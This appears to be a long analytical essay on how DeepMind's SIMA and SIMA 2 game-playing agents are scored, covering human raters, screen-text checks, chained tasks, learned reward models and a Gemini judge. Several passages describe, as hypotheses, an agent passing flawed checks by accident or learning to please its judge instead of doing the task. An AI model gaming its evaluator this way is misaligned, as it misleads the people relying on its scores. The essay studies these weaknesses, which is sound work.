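The human results, however, show a weakness in the chaining argument. If each of the twelve instructions had an independent 60 percent chance of success, an expert would complete the whole series without a strict failure about once in 460 attempts. Experienced players obviously manage two-minute jobs in No Man's Sky far more often than that. Many episodes that failed the test must therefore contain mistakes that players can recover from or that don't matter for a longer job, which makes a strict failure a poor predictor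 of whether the whole job would fail.

How strict a test should be also depends on what the agent is for. Moufarek and Bolton (2026), in *From Atari to EVE Online*, suggest that a general game-playing agent could be a companion for players or test games during development. Few players would mind if a companion briefly opened the wrong menu, as a human teammate might. The same mistake matters more in testing, because if the game then crashes, the developers have to find out which action caused it.

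The rule is most useful as a second judgement, alongside one on completion. Judges already watch the recording, so they could record both whether the agent did what the instruction asked and whether it did anything irrelevant first. This would preserve the strict score and also distinguish the player who took a wrong turn from the one who never recharged the beam. Judges could also record whether the extra action had any lasting effect in the game, which would help with the objection about harmless behaviour.

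### What SIMA 2 kept and what it changed

For SIMA 2, people again judged videos of tasks in six games: Goat Simulator 3, Hydroneer, No Man's Sky, Satisfactory, Valheim and Wobbly Life. Each video received five independent ratings because raters do not always agree on whether a task succeeded. As in 2024, the researchers do not publish an agreement rate or describe how they combined the ratings.

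The team also collected side-by-side comparisons, in which a rater sees two attempts at the same instruction and decides which one carried it out better. Both types of judgement helped to calibrate the trained models that score the agent. A rater comparing two attempts could notice a detour that would not affect a pass-or-fail rating of completion. If two agents both mine the oxygen, a rater may prefer the one that went straight to it. That agent may also have been faster, and the rater's choice would not show whether speed or directness was the reason.

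*SIMA 2* does not include the rule against irrelevant first actions. Its description of human evaluation mentions only that raters assess task completion. The appendices cover skill categories, further demonstrations and self-improvement results, but contain no instructions for raters. The paper also omits the requirement of 16 hours' experience and does not state whether raters knew when they were watching a person. The 2024 technical report has no appendix with rater instructions either, so the one sentence about irrelevant actions is all that DeepMind has published on how SIMA's judges should treat them.

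The raters may still have followed the old rule, since the SIMA 2 team describes its three types of evaluation as continuing the 2024 approach. If the team dropped the rule, SIMA 2's human-judged scores are completion rates. Google DeepMind's announcement of *SIMA 2* calls the results "task completion success rates", which could be true in either case.

In 2024, the comparison with people covered only one additional set of tasks in one game. For SIMA 2, the team recorded people on all of its evaluation tasks and, in the training games, used players who already knew each game. It scored them both with and without the agents' time limits. The players often ran out of time, and the team attributes their difficulties mainly to inattention at the start, delays in the computer system and the fine motor control that the games require. The team does not list unnecessary actions, which Abi Raad and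 colleagues had singled out in their examples. This may be because the tasks or time limits were different, or because raters no longer failed people for detours.

Time limits can also penalise detours, even if raters are not told to do so. Some tasks allowed only three seconds, and a player who opens the wrong menu first will probably not finish in that time. But time limits, like completion times in the Playhouse, do not distinguish detours from slow play. On longer tasks, the agent may have time to take a detour and still pass.

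In the new evaluation, SIMA 2 roughly doubled the success rate of its predecessor. The comparison is fair to the extent that raters applied the same standard to both agents. The earlier 34 percent in No Man's Sky is not a suitable baseline for the improvement, because the team retested the original SIMA on new tasks that the announcement describes as "much more difficult".

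## Automatic checks from simulator state, screen text and key presses

Expert ratings are too slow and expensive for testing an agent throughout its training, so SIMA's developers scored as many tasks as they could with software. In the research worlds, the software reads the result from the simulator. In commercial games, it has to use the words and colours on the screen and the keys the agent presses. Once written, a check costs little to rerun and applies the same rule every time, but it detects only the events its author specified.

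### Distractors and interruptions

SIMA's ground-truth tests ran in three research environments: the Playhouse, WorldLab and Construction Lab. The Playhouse by then had better graphics and new activities such as cooking. WorldLab has sensors, doors and other simple mechanisms, and in Construction Lab agents join blocks into ramps, bridges and moving contraptions. A test can depend on the agent's position ("move forward"), on an object ("lift the green cube") or on a more involved change ("use the knife to chop the carrots"). Abi Raad and colleagues ran each task in these worlds several times and used some for quick feedback during training.

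Many of the tasks include distractors, which are objects other than the one the instruction names. If the agent interacts with a distractor, the episode immediately counts as a failure, even if the agent might have completed the task later. The Playhouse's scripted Lift task had already worked in much the same way.

This rule lowers the score of an agent that ignores its instructions. Suppose an agent is told to lift the green cube in a room that also contains a red cube and a green ball, but it picks up one object after another at random. With enough time, it will lift the green cube in every episode, so a completion rule gives it 100 percent. Under the distractor rule, it passes only if it picks up the green cube first, which happens a third of the time. The choice of distractors also affects the score. An agent that has learned colours but not shapes would pass half the time in this room,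 because it can't tell the green cube from the green ball. If the red cube were the only distractor, the same agent would pass every time.

The rule is a good test for wrong targets, but it only detects interactions with distractors. An agent that circles the room before lifting the cube can still pass. Abi Raad and colleagues also don't define what counts as interacting. If collisions count, an agent fails for clumsily brushing against the red cube on its way to the green one, but if only grasping counts, it can push the red cube across the room and still pass.

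Ending the episode at the first mistake also loses information, as it did in the Lift task. If the test recorded the first contact with a distractor and let the episode continue, researchers would have both a completion rate and a strict success rate for the same attempts. They could also compare every object's position before and after the episode and list the changes that the instruction didn't call for. The technical report describes neither measurement.

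Interruption tasks test whether an agent switches goals when it receives a new instruction before finishing the first. If an agent heading for the green cube is told to go to the door instead, every further step towards the cube is now an extra action, although the same step was correct a moment earlier. An agent fails if it always finishes what it has started, or if it guesses its goal from the scene, because the scene hasn't changed.

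Abi Raad and colleagues don't specify how quickly the agent has to switch. Some delay has to be allowed, because SIMA chooses its actions in groups of eight and may already have chosen a few steps towards the old goal. The test also doesn't show whether the agent took a detour on the way to the second goal.

The researchers report only an average score for each environment, with no separate scores for distractor or interruption tasks. SIMA did better in the Playhouse and WorldLab than in the commercial games, and Construction Lab was also difficult for it. The researchers attribute this to the Playhouse and WorldLab being simpler. The averages don't show whether SIMA rarely touched the wrong object in those two environments, or touched it often but did well enough on tasks without distractors to offset those failures.

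### Reading the screen and the keyboard

In a commercial game, a typical programmatic evaluation has four steps.

1. A script loads a saved game and gives the agent its instruction.
2. While the agent plays, software captures the screen and applies optical character recognition, which converts pictures of letters into text.
3. The software searches this text for words that the game displays when the requested event happens.
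4. If the words appear before the time limit, the episode passes.

In 2024, the SIMA team used this method mainly in No Man's Sky and Valheim because both display a lot of text. The No Man's Sky tasks included mining carbon, salt or ferrite, using the analysis visor and opening the exosuit menu. In Valheim, the agent had to collect wood, stone or raspberries, use the workbench or cook food. The method covers very little in games that show fewer messages.

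Some checks also require particular key presses or mouse actions. *SIMA 2* adds rules about pixel colours, which might detect that a menu tab has lit up. Each signal alone is weak evidence, because a key press shows what the agent tried to do but not whether it worked, and an on-screen message can appear when the agent wasn't trying to cause the event it reports. A check for "collect wood" that requires both the message and a press of the pick-up key just beforehand would reject some accidents that either signal alone would let through.

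The team's simplest test can be scored from key presses alone. The researchers show the agent a still image from a game, give it an instruction such as "jump", and check which action it chooses. They don't have to load the game. Abi Raad and colleagues found these tests useful as an early signal but unreliable for predicting success on longer tasks. The tests could be a convenient way to look for extra actions, since the correct response is often a single key, but the technical report does not state whether pressing a second key as well counts as a failure. Even if it does, the tests can't show what the agent does after it jumps.

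For SIMA 2, the team extended programmatic evaluation to eight games and often increased the number of tasks tenfold or more. The team still has to write each check by hand, and the requested result has to leave a recognisable trace on screen or in the agent's actions. These requirements affect which instructions the automatic tests include. "Open the inventory" is much easier to check than "take the pitchfork from the person shoveling hay", because no message is likely to confirm that the agent chose the right person.

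### Wood collected by accident

Suppose an agent in Valheim is told to "collect wood" but heads for some raspberry bushes instead and picks up a branch by chance on the way. The game reports that the character has gained wood, the software detects the word, and the episode passes. This result is correct as a measure of completion, but it is a false pass if the test is meant to show that the agent followed the instruction. An agent that stripped every raspberry bush in sight before looking for wood would also pass.

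Such checks depend little on what the player was trying to do. For example, the SIMA 2 team created practice tasks for reinforcement learning partly by running verification functions over all the recordings of people playing, to find points where someone had completed a goal. The team then paired each point with a nearby game state from which the agent could attempt the same goal. The functions could find completed goals even when people were playing freely, because they respond to the event whether or not anyone asked for it. This makes them useful for finding tasks, but it also means an agent can pass by accident.

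Accidental passes raise weak agents' scores more than strong agents' scores. If one episode in ten produces some wood by chance, whatever the agent is doing, an agent that deliberately succeeds half the time scores 55 percent, because it also passes a tenth of the episodes it would otherwise have failed. An agent that deliberately succeeds 10 percent of the time scores 19 percent. The better agent deliberately succeeds five times as often, but its score is less than three times as high.

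One result in *SIMA 2* suggests that aimless behaviour seldom passes these tests. The team tested Gemini models that had not been trained on gameplay in SIMA 2's ten training environments. Gemini Flash-Lite, the type of model on which SIMA 2 is based, succeeded in 3.2 percent of tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0 percent. These rates are low even if every success was accidental. However, the untrained models had trouble acting at all, despite considerable work on their prompts, so they had few chances to succeed by accident. An agent that plays fluently without being given the instruction would be a better control.

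Checks can also fail agents that did everything right. An agent might chop down a tree and collect the wood as instructed, but the software could misread a letter of the on-screen message against bright snow, or miss the message because it fades between two captured frames. The episode would then count as a failure, much as the Playhouse script rejected the answer "cyan" because the word wasn't on its list.

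Human play helps to expose such errors. If experienced players find a task easy but are nearly always scored as failing it, the check is probably at fault. The SIMA 2 team could have used its recordings of human players to find these cases, but it doesn't publish how often its checks produce false passes or false failures. People could estimate both rates by rescoring a sample of the automatically scored episodes.

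### Text that must stay on the screen

The SIMA 2 team revised its tests as SIMA Evaluation Suite 2.0 and describes three changes to the automatic scoring. In one, the expected text must now stay on the screen for several seconds, where that makes sense for the task. Previously, an episode passed as soon as the software first detected the text.

An agent told to "open the exosuit menu" could flip through every menu in the game, spending half a second on each. It would pass under the old rule as soon as the right menu appeared, but the new rule requires it to stay on that menu. The team says this selects for more intentional behaviour, because an agent that considers the task complete will pause.

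The new rule fails an agent that reaches the right result by accident and moves on, as well as one that closes the menu again because it doesn't stop when it is done. But the rule doesn't check anything that happened before the text appeared. An agent could open five wrong menus, find the exosuit menu on the sixth attempt and stay there, and it would pass if it did so within the time limit.

The rule probably helps little in the wood example. A menu usually stays open until the player closes it, but a notice about a collected item typically disappears after a fixed time. If that time is shorter than the rule requires, no agent can pass. If it is long enough, an agent can pass while running to the raspberries. This may be why the team applied the requirement only to "applicable tasks", which it doesn't list.

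An agent can also stay in a menu because it is stuck and has stopped producing useful actions. The published rule relies on the screen, where the text persists just as it would if the agent had recognised that it had finished. Requiring the agent to state that the task is complete, which SIMA 2 can do, would help to distinguish the two cases.

### A limit on actions after completion

For some tasks, the team also limited how many actions the agent could perform after completing the task. This limit tests whether agents recognise that they have finished and shows whether users can chain instructions.

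This is the most direct published test for failure to stop. Agent C in the opening example, which mined the oxygen and went on to mine carbon, would exceed a tight limit and fail. Agent B, which opened an unrelated menu first, would pass, because the limit applies only once the oxygen is in the inventory. The test also doesn't penalize extra actions in the middle of the task.

The limit is hard to choose. With a limit of zero, an agent would fail for key presses it sent before the screen showed the result, but a generous limit could let a real extra action pass. The number of actions is also a poor measure of whether the agent changed anything in the game, because opening a menu takes one key press, while a harmless turn of the camera can take many small mouse movements. *SIMA 2* doesn't give the limit, the size of the subset, or how it counts actions.

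SIMA 2 had also practised staying still during training, whereas the 2024 report describes nothing similar for SIMA. On tasks with an action limit, SIMA 2 could therefore beat its predecessor by stopping after it mined, even if it was no better at mining. Stopping is a real improvement for the user, but a combined success rate does not distinguish it from more reliable mining.

### Chained instructions

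The remaining change greatly increased the number of sequential tasks, in which the agent receives each instruction only after completing the previous one. The sequence counts as a success only if the agent completes every step.

Even a fairly reliable agent will fail many chains of steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, a chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent with an 80 percent success rate per step therefore completes a four-step chain only about 41 percent of the time.

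| Success per step | Two steps | Four steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49% | 24% | 6% |
| 80% | 64% | 41% | 17% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% |

Real steps are not independent. An agent that can navigate a game's menus for the first instruction can probably do so for the third, which makes complete chains more common than the table suggests. An early mistake can also make later steps more likely to fail. If the agent wanders off after gathering wood, the workbench it needs next may be out of sight.

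Chains are therefore good at detecting deviations that have consequences. They need no separate rules against wandering off, leaving a menu open or using up the wood, because each of these can make a later step fail. Chains also avoid one objection to SIMA's human judging, which is that judges had to fail a player for opening the wrong menu even if it made no difference, whereas a harmless detour in a chain only delays the player.

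For the same reason, chains don't detect detours that leave the agent able to finish the steps. An agent that pays little attention to its instructions can even do well on them. For example, if the chain is "collect wood", "collect stone", "collect raspberries", an agent that continuously gathers everything within reach will eventually produce the message for each step, so it could complete all three without distinguishing between them. A chain that required the agent to collect wood and then leave the stone alone would expose this behaviour, but it would need a check that the agent had not collected stone.

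Scoring errors also compound, because the agent gets its next instruction only after the software registers that the previous one is complete. If a check misses 5 percent of completions, a perfect agent will finish only 81 percent of four-step chains and get stuck waiting for the next instruction in the rest.

The comparison with people is slightly uneven on these tasks. Human players received all the steps at once and were told to complete them one at a time, in order. They could plan ahead, for example by gathering wood near the workbench, whereas the agent could not know it would need a workbench. But players could also more easily mix up the order or forget a step.

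### SIMA 2's success rates

Google DeepMind's announcement of *SIMA 2* compares the two agents with people on tasks from all the training games. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025) reports the figures below, and the share of the human rate is calculated from them.

| Player | Success rate | Share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| SIMA | 31% | 44% |
| SIMA 2 | 65% | 92% |
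| People | 71% | 100% |

SIMA 2 more than doubled SIMA's score and closed 34 percentage points of the 40-point gap between SIMA and people. The technical report describes SIMA 2 as "effectively doubling the success rate" and calls the improvement remarkably consistent across human-judged and automatically scored tasks. The report charts the two kinds of task separately, but its text gives no percentages for either.

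The technical report treats the human rate without time limits as an approximate upper bound. SiliconANGLE does not specify whether the 71 percent is that rate or the human rate under the agents' time limits. If the players faced time limits, the six-point gap understates how far SIMA 2 is from what an experienced player can do without them. If they had unlimited time, SIMA 2 could be even closer to people who play under the agents' time limits.

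Episodes may also have ended differently for people and the agent. When the team records people on preset tasks, the episode typically ends at the time limit or when the player decides that they have succeeded. *SIMA 2* does not state whether this also applied to the human baseline. If it did, players could end the episode instead of having to stay still, so the limit on actions after completion would hardly have tested them.

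The announcement labels these figures as completion rates, but some of the automatic tasks also require the agent to stop. The 65 percent is not an adherence rate either, because most of the published automatic rules do not cover what the agent does before it reaches the result.

Chained tasks also complicate the claim that performance doubled. Suppose every task were a chain of four independent steps. Success rates of 31 and 65 percent would then correspond to 75 and 90 percent per step, an improvement of a fifth, and the human rate would correspond to 92 percent. The real suite also contains many single instructions, so the true improvement per step differs, but the example shows how much the apparent size of an improvement depends on task length.

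*SIMA 2* also breaks the results down by eight skills.

| Skill | Example tasks |
|---|---|
| Interaction | Use a workbench, talk to a character |
| Navigation | Exit the house, run to the starship |
| Menu use | Open the inventory, place a waypoint on the map |
| Tool use | Equip the hammer, scan for resources |
| Construction | Craft a stone axe, repair a wall |
| Object management | Drop a stone, purchase a chair |
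| Resource gathering | Pick berries, mine limestone |
| Combat | Hunt a deer, defeat a greyling |

The agent came close to people in interaction and object management, but was further behind in resource gathering and combat. People did much better at combat without the time limit. The team attributes the difficulty of combat partly to the motor control it requires. To hunt a deer in Valheim, a player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind, attack quickly, and chase the deer if it escapes. The instruction "hunt a deer" doesn't mention crouching or the wind, so a rule against extra actions would have to allow both as necessary preparation.

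The gap in resource gathering is more relevant to adherence, because agents can easily collect the wrong thing. But the results don't show why the agent failed, for example whether it mined the wrong material or never reached the right one. Some of the difference between skills could also come from the scoring, since the mix of methods may vary by skill. Games often print a message when a player collects a resource, which suits automatic checks, whereas a request such as "lick a tire" is more likely to need a human judge.

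### Why the original SIMA scores lower than in 2024

SIMA's 2024 results look better than its 31 percent on the new suite. In Goat Simulator 3, it completed 40 percent of the tasks, according to *One Agent, Many Environments*, a summary of the 2024 work. The SIMA 2 team attributes the lower scores to more demanding tests. On some tasks, the scoring now requires text to persist and the agent to hold back after finishing. An agent that fails one step of a chain also gets no credit for the chain, so the same behavior can score lower than it did in 2024.

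The instructions have also become more complex. SIMA is poorly equipped for this because it trained mainly on short tasks and learned its vocabulary entirely from the annotated gameplay. SIMA 2's language model starts with a far larger vocabulary. SIMA might therefore fail a new instruction because of an unfamiliar word, before the test can show whether it avoids irrelevant actions.

The wider range of games may have hurt SIMA too. SIMA 2 trained in seven commercial games, including Hydroneer and Wobbly Life, which the main 2024 agent did not train on, and Space Engineers, which joined the project later. The technical report doesn't mention retraining SIMA for the comparison. If the team used the 2024 agent unchanged, some of the games that SIMA 2 had trained in were new to SIMA. The comparison would still fairly show which agent works better, but it would be a less clean measure of how much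 building on Gemini helped.

The published scores can't separate these explanations. One way to do so would be to rescore the 2024 recordings under the new rules. Any drop would be due to the scoring alone, and for tasks with an action limit, the drop would show how often SIMA had carried on after finishing. The team reports no such rescoring.

### Why agreement between the two task sets proves little

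SIMA 2 improved about as much on human-judged tasks as on automatically scored ones, so exploiting weaknesses in the automatic checks is unlikely to explain most of its gain. SIMA 2 trained on rewards from such checks and might have learned, for example, to trigger messages in ways no user would accept. But that should have raised its scores more on automatic tasks than on tasks where people watch the recording.

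The two kinds of evaluation use different tasks, because the team turned to human raters when it couldn't easily write an automatic check. The human-judged tasks come from six commercial games, while the automatic ones also include Space Engineers and the three research worlds. The similar averages could easily be a coincidence of how hard the tasks are, so they don't show that the two evaluations measure the same thing.

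The ratio between two agents' scores can stay the same when the scoring rule changes. For example, this would happen if raters failed a quarter of each agent's completed episodes because of irrelevant first actions that the automatic checks ignore.

| | Original agent | New agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed, human-judged tasks | 40% | 80% | 2.0 |
| Passed by raters after failing detours | 30% | 60% | 2.0 |
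| Passed by automatic checks, other tasks | 30% | 60% | 2.0 |

The last two rows have the same success rate, but one measures strict success and the other measures completion. The new agent takes detours in as large a share of its completed episodes as the old one, but the comparison doesn't show this. The rates can match simply because the automatic tasks are harder to complete. This possibility matters for SIMA 2 because the team hasn't published whether its raters still failed agents for irrelevant first actions.

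A proper comparison would apply both methods to the same episodes. Even then, matching pass rates would not show that the methods agree. If raters and automatic checks each passed 60 out of 100 episodes, they could have passed the same 60, or they could have only 20 passes in common and disagree on the other 80 episodes. The informative cases are those that the software passes and the raters fail. Someone would have to watch them and note whether the agent took a detour, carried on too long or picked up the wood by accident.

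## Trained models as judges of success

Hand-written checks miss much of what a person would notice, and people are too slow to watch every episode of a training run. A model trained to imitate people's judgements can assess far more episodes. DeepMind built such judges for the Playhouse in 2022 and 2023 and used one with SIMA 2 in 2025. A judge can score a finished agent or supply the reward from which an agent learns. If it fails to detect detours, it scores the finished agent too highly and gives the learning agent no incentive to stop taking them.

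### Marking progress and mistakes

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* started from MIA, the 2021 Playhouse agent. People gave MIA instructions in five-minute sessions. Annotators later watched the recordings from the agent's viewpoint and clicked on the moments when it made progress or went backwards, rather than passing or failing the whole session. They made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 sessions, or about 14 per session. Some recordings showed two people. In others, a second person took over when the agent was failing, finished the task and handed back control, so the same recording contained a mistake and its correction.

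The annotators' instructions address extra actions much more explicitly than any of the other Playhouse tests do. Annotators had to mark a negative event whenever the solver made a clear mistake or did "something that is not relevant to the instruction". For the request "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom", the negative examples included picking up any other object, wandering into a different room, saying random words and knocking things over. Picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf each earned a positive mark.

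A negative mark is less severe than a failure, because an episode can get one for a detour and still get a positive mark for finishing the task. These marks could have shown how often agents did something extra on the way to completing a task. But the team used them only to train a reward model and published no breakdown of the negative marks by type.

### Learning from pairs of moments

The reward model has the same basic architecture as the agent. It takes in the images and dialogue up to a given moment and outputs a single number, the utility, which should be higher the better the episode has gone so far. Training picks two moments from one episode, *t*₁ and a later *t*₂, and compares their utilities *u*₁ and *u*₂:

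$$L = \begin{cases} -\ln \sigma(u_2 - u_1) & \text{if there are only positive marks between } t_1 \text{ and } t_2 \\ -\ln \sigma(u_1 - u_2) & \text{if there are only negative marks} \\ C\,(u_2 - u_1)^2 & \text{if there are no marks} \end{cases}$$

The logistic function σ turns a difference in utility into a probability that people prefer one moment to the other. If there are only positive marks between the two moments and the model rates the later one 2 points higher, σ is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the model rates it 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The last line, weighted by a constant *C*, keeps the utility steady while nothing notable happens. The team calls this method inter-temporal Bradley-Terry, after a standard model of choices between two options. Comparing moments within an episode means people don't have to compare two sessions with different rooms and tasks.

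The team also created artificial failures. In about a third of cases, it swapped the setter's instruction for one from another episode, or replaced the agent's words with unrelated ones. An episode in which the agent neatly builds a tower counts as a failure when it is paired with an instruction to fetch a book. This trains the reward model to check behaviour against the instruction, not just to recognise competent play.

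The loss gives the model little information about how much a detour should matter. Suppose an agent picks up a red duck, puts it down and then places the orange duck on the shelf. The model learns that the utility should fall at the first step and rise at the last. But training skips pairs with both kinds of mark between them, so the model doesn't learn from this episode whether the end should rate higher than the beginning. The team acknowledges that its method treats every mark as equally important.

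During reinforcement learning, the agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)$$

These rewards sum over an episode to the final utility minus the initial utility. If picking up the red duck lowers the utility by 1 and putting it down raises it by 1, the detour doesn't change the total reward. It reduces the total only if the utility stays lower afterwards. Agents also have a reason to hurry, because training discounts future reward by 4 percent per step, so a reward 20 steps away counts for less than half as much as an immediate one.

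### What the Playhouse agents gained

The team continued MIA's behavioural cloning and added reinforcement learning with this reward. The agent practised in recreated rooms while the software replayed a recording of the setter. The team then used the Standardised Test Suite's method to test the agent on 162 scenarios from sessions in which people had tried to think of instructions that would be hard for it.

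The agent trained on feedback did significantly better than the agent trained by imitation alone. It also beat an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters (165 million versus 71 million). In live sessions, the feedback-trained agent succeeded 89 percent of the time, about 93 percent of the human rate.

People judged both tests, so errors in the reward model can't have inflated the results directly. But the tests recorded only success, not the negative events that annotators had marked for training. The success rate would have risen whether the agent learned to avoid picking up the wrong objects or to grasp the right ones more reliably. The agent also finished tasks faster, but the discount on later rewards could explain that even if it took just as many detours.

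The team also trained an agent with the scripted rewards from the six probe tasks, such as Lift and Position. It did well on those tasks but scored poorly on the 162 scenarios and struggled in live sessions. The team presumes the agent could not generalise to the variety of things people ask for. The scripts may also have rewarded behaviour that people would reject, such as moving the wrong object in Position. SIMA 2's hand-written reward functions cover a much broader set of tasks, many of which people suggested while exploring the games.

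The team warns that a learned reward could make agents short-sighted, so that they avoid an action annotators often marked as a mistake even when it is the only way to reach the goal. For example, an agent may have to move a lamp to get the ball behind it. If annotators usually gave negative marks for handling objects the setter hadn't named, the agent could learn to leave the lamp alone and never reach the ball.

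A reward model is also most reliable for behaviour similar to what its annotators saw, so people have to mark new recordings as the agent changes. The team tried this with tower building, collecting 55,000 episodes with the original agent, training a new agent on the feedback, and then collecting another 66,000 episodes with the new agent. The agent from the second round scored higher than people on tower-building scenarios. This shows that the process can be repeated, but the test covered only one type of task, and each round needed a lot of new annotation.

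### Asking a model whether the agent succeeded

A success detector labels a recording as a success or a failure, without tracking progress from moment to moment. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) built one from Flamingo, a DeepMind model that takes in images and text and produces text. They turned each instruction into a question, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?", and trained the model to answer yes or no.

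The training data came from 546,887 Playhouse recordings, most of them made for the Standardised Test Suite, whose human raters had marked when the agent first succeeded. The method has four steps:

1. If several raters judged the same recording, the majority decides whether it was a success. The median of their marks gives the moment of success.
2. Software cuts the recording into clips of about seven seconds and keeps eight frames from each.
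3. A clip gets the answer "yes" if it ends after the moment of success, and "no" otherwise.
4. After training, the model judges each clip of a new recording separately. The episode passes if it answers "yes" to any of them.

Steps 3 and 4 make this a test of whether the agent completes the task. An agent passes even if it moves three other objects before the cactus, or places the cactus correctly and then carries it off. The labels also cannot record that an agent succeeded but did something extra.

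Passing an episode when any single clip is judged successful also increases false passes. If the model wrongly classifies 5 percent of unsuccessful clips as successful, and its errors are independent, a failed episode with three clips passes 14 percent of the time. An agent that handles one object after another may produce more clips that look like success, so the error may favour agents that take detours.

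Du and colleagues compared Flamingo with a detector built for the Suite. The table gives balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50 percent and human raters scored about 88 percent.

| Test episodes | Purpose-built detector | Fine-tuned Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| New recordings of familiar agents and tasks | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| New agents, familiar tasks | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| New agents, new tasks | 49.9% | 59.3% |

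Both detectors performed well on new agents, which matters for training because an agent's behaviour changes as it learns. They did much worse on new tasks, which included words missing from the training data, such as "hit", "train engine" and "square". The purpose-built detector did no better than guessing on these tasks. Flamingo scored almost 10 points higher, which suggests that its earlier training on text and images helped, but it was still much closer to guessing than to human accuracy.

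An accuracy of 59 percent is too low for comparing agents. Suppose one agent succeeds 80 percent of the time and another 40 percent, and the detector is equally accurate on successes and failures. At 85 percent accuracy, the measured success rates would be 71 and 43 percent. At 59.3 percent, they would be 56 and 48 percent, even though the first agent succeeds twice as often.

Unfamiliar images caused fewer problems than unfamiliar tasks. In a separate experiment, Du and colleagues trained detectors on recordings of a robot arm inserting gears into a base and removing them. When they switched to a camera on the other side, the purpose-built detectors lost between 11 and 48 percentage points, and Flamingo lost between 5 and 8. When they put extra objects in the basket, Flamingo lost at most 4.5 points. The extra objects tested whether clutter confused the detector, whereas SIMA's distractor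 tasks test whether the agent touches the wrong object.

The gear episodes also had a stricter passing rule. The first clip had to show the task undone and the last clip had to show it done, so a robot that inserted a gear and knocked it out again would fail. Under the same rule, a Playhouse agent that carried the cactus away would fail, but one that moved other objects first could still pass.

Everyday video was harder still. On recordings from head-mounted cameras of people cooking, cleaning and gardening, the fine-tuned model reached 99 percent accuracy in training but only 62 percent on new videos. Du and colleagues called for a thorough study of false positives and false negatives before anyone used such a detector as a reward. That advice still applies, although their Flamingo model had only 3 billion parameters and its accuracy is weak evidence of how the much newer Gemini models would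 perform.

### SIMA 2's Gemini judge

The SIMA 2 team used a Gemini model to judge the agent when it practised without human demonstrations. The model scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more counts as success. The scoring rubric covers several aspects of performance, including task completion and directedness, which *SIMA 2* defines as "not performing unnecessary actions". This definition applies to the whole episode, including what the agent does after finishing the task, unlike the rule for SIMA's human judges.

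The team adjusted the judge's prompt on a small set of recordings until the scores agreed with people's choices between pairs of attempts. *SIMA 2* doesn't print the rubric, even in its appendices, or specify how much directedness counts towards the score. It also doesn't report how often the judge's scores agreed with human judgments.

Pairs can teach a judge about detours only if some of them contain two successful attempts, one more direct than the other. If most pairs contain one success and one failure, a judge could match people's choices by looking only at whether the task was completed. Pairs also can't show where to set the pass mark, because adding ten points to every score would leave the order within each pair unchanged but turn every score from 40 to 49 into a pass. The team could have checked the pass mark against its pass-or-fail ratings, but its account of how it wrote the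 prompt mentions only pairs.

### Passing 50 with unnecessary actions

Whether an agent can wander and still pass depends on how the judge combines the parts of the rubric. In the simplest case, completion and directedness are each worth a fixed share of the 100 points. The table shows the scores that two invented agents would get, one that completes the task but performs unnecessary actions throughout, and one that heads straight for the target but never finishes.

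| Points for completion / directedness | Completes but wanders | Direct but doesn't complete |
|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 70, pass | 30, fail |
| 50 / 50 | 50, pass | 50, pass |
| 30 / 70 | 30, fail | 70, pass |

The two agents' scores always add up to 100, so at least one agent scores 50 or more whatever the weights. A simple sum with a threshold of 50 therefore can't require both completion and directedness. Adding other criteria to the rubric doesn't help if both agents do well on them.

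Other rules could require both completion and directedness. For instance, the judge could give 40 points for completion and award up to 60 for directedness only if the agent completed the task. An agent that finished but wandered throughout would score 40 and fail, and one that never finished would score 0. The judge could also cap the score at 49 if the agent did anything irrelevant. Gemini may not add up points at all, since a language model given a rubric can still score by overall impression. The known details of the rubric fit all of these methods, so a score above 50 can't be read as strict success.

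Directedness could still affect what the agent learns from attempts that pass, but only if training favours those with higher scores, such as a 90 over a 60. Training would then encourage the agent to drop its detours. *SIMA 2* states that the agent trains on its scored experience, but not how the scores affect the training.

Developers could test the judge by having a person perform each task twice, once as directly as possible and once with several unrelated menus opened along the way. The difference between the scores would show how much the judge penalises detours, and the second score would show whether such an attempt still passes. The same method could test detours at the start, in the middle and after completion. It would take little work because the extra actions are known in advance, so nobody has to search the recordings for them.

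### Practising on a fixed set of tasks in ASKA

The team tested this form of self-improvement in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. In the first experiment, people supplied a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries, putting out a campfire, moving closer to a rain collector and opening the menu of a workshop hut. The agent attempted the tasks, Gemini scored the attempts, and the agent trained on the results. The team repeated this cycle several times.

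At first, SIMA 2 scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of reference recordings by people who had played ASKA for at least several hours.

The same judge supplied the training signal and scored the final agent, which makes the result hard to interpret. Suppose the agent puts out the campfire in 10 percent of its attempts. In another 10 percent, it ends up standing where a rock hides the flames, and the judge mistakenly passes it. If the agent trains on every attempt that passes, half of its examples show it standing behind a rock. Its score could eventually rise from 20 to 100 percent while its true success rate rises from 10 to only 50 percent.

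Nothing in *SIMA 2* suggests that this happened. The paper describes and illustrates the agent learning to recognise the rain collector and put out a campfire, but examples can't show how much of the increase was real. To measure that, people could rate recordings from the first and last rounds, or the team could use its programmatic tests for ASKA, which it had already run on SIMA 2 before self-improvement. The paper gives no results from either method for the agent after practice.

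Beating the human average is even harder to interpret. The agent may have become better at the tasks or at what the judge rewards. Directedness could account for part of the difference, because people tend to look around and fidget, which may lower their scores even when they complete every task. If the judge penalised this, the agent's higher score could be a real improvement in adherence, but the combined score doesn't show whether it is.

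### Progress through the game

In the second ASKA experiment, another Gemini model, the task setter, proposed tasks that the agent could probably manage in its current situation. The team prompted it to focus on gathering, crafting, menus and building. It also received the judge's scores and could give the agent more practice in its weaker skills. For example, ASKA's crafting menu differs greatly from those in the training games, and the agent learned to use it only after focused practice.

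This feedback makes the judge's errors matter more. If the judge passes failed attempts at crafting, the task setter may move on to other tasks, and the agent gets less practice at a skill it still lacks.

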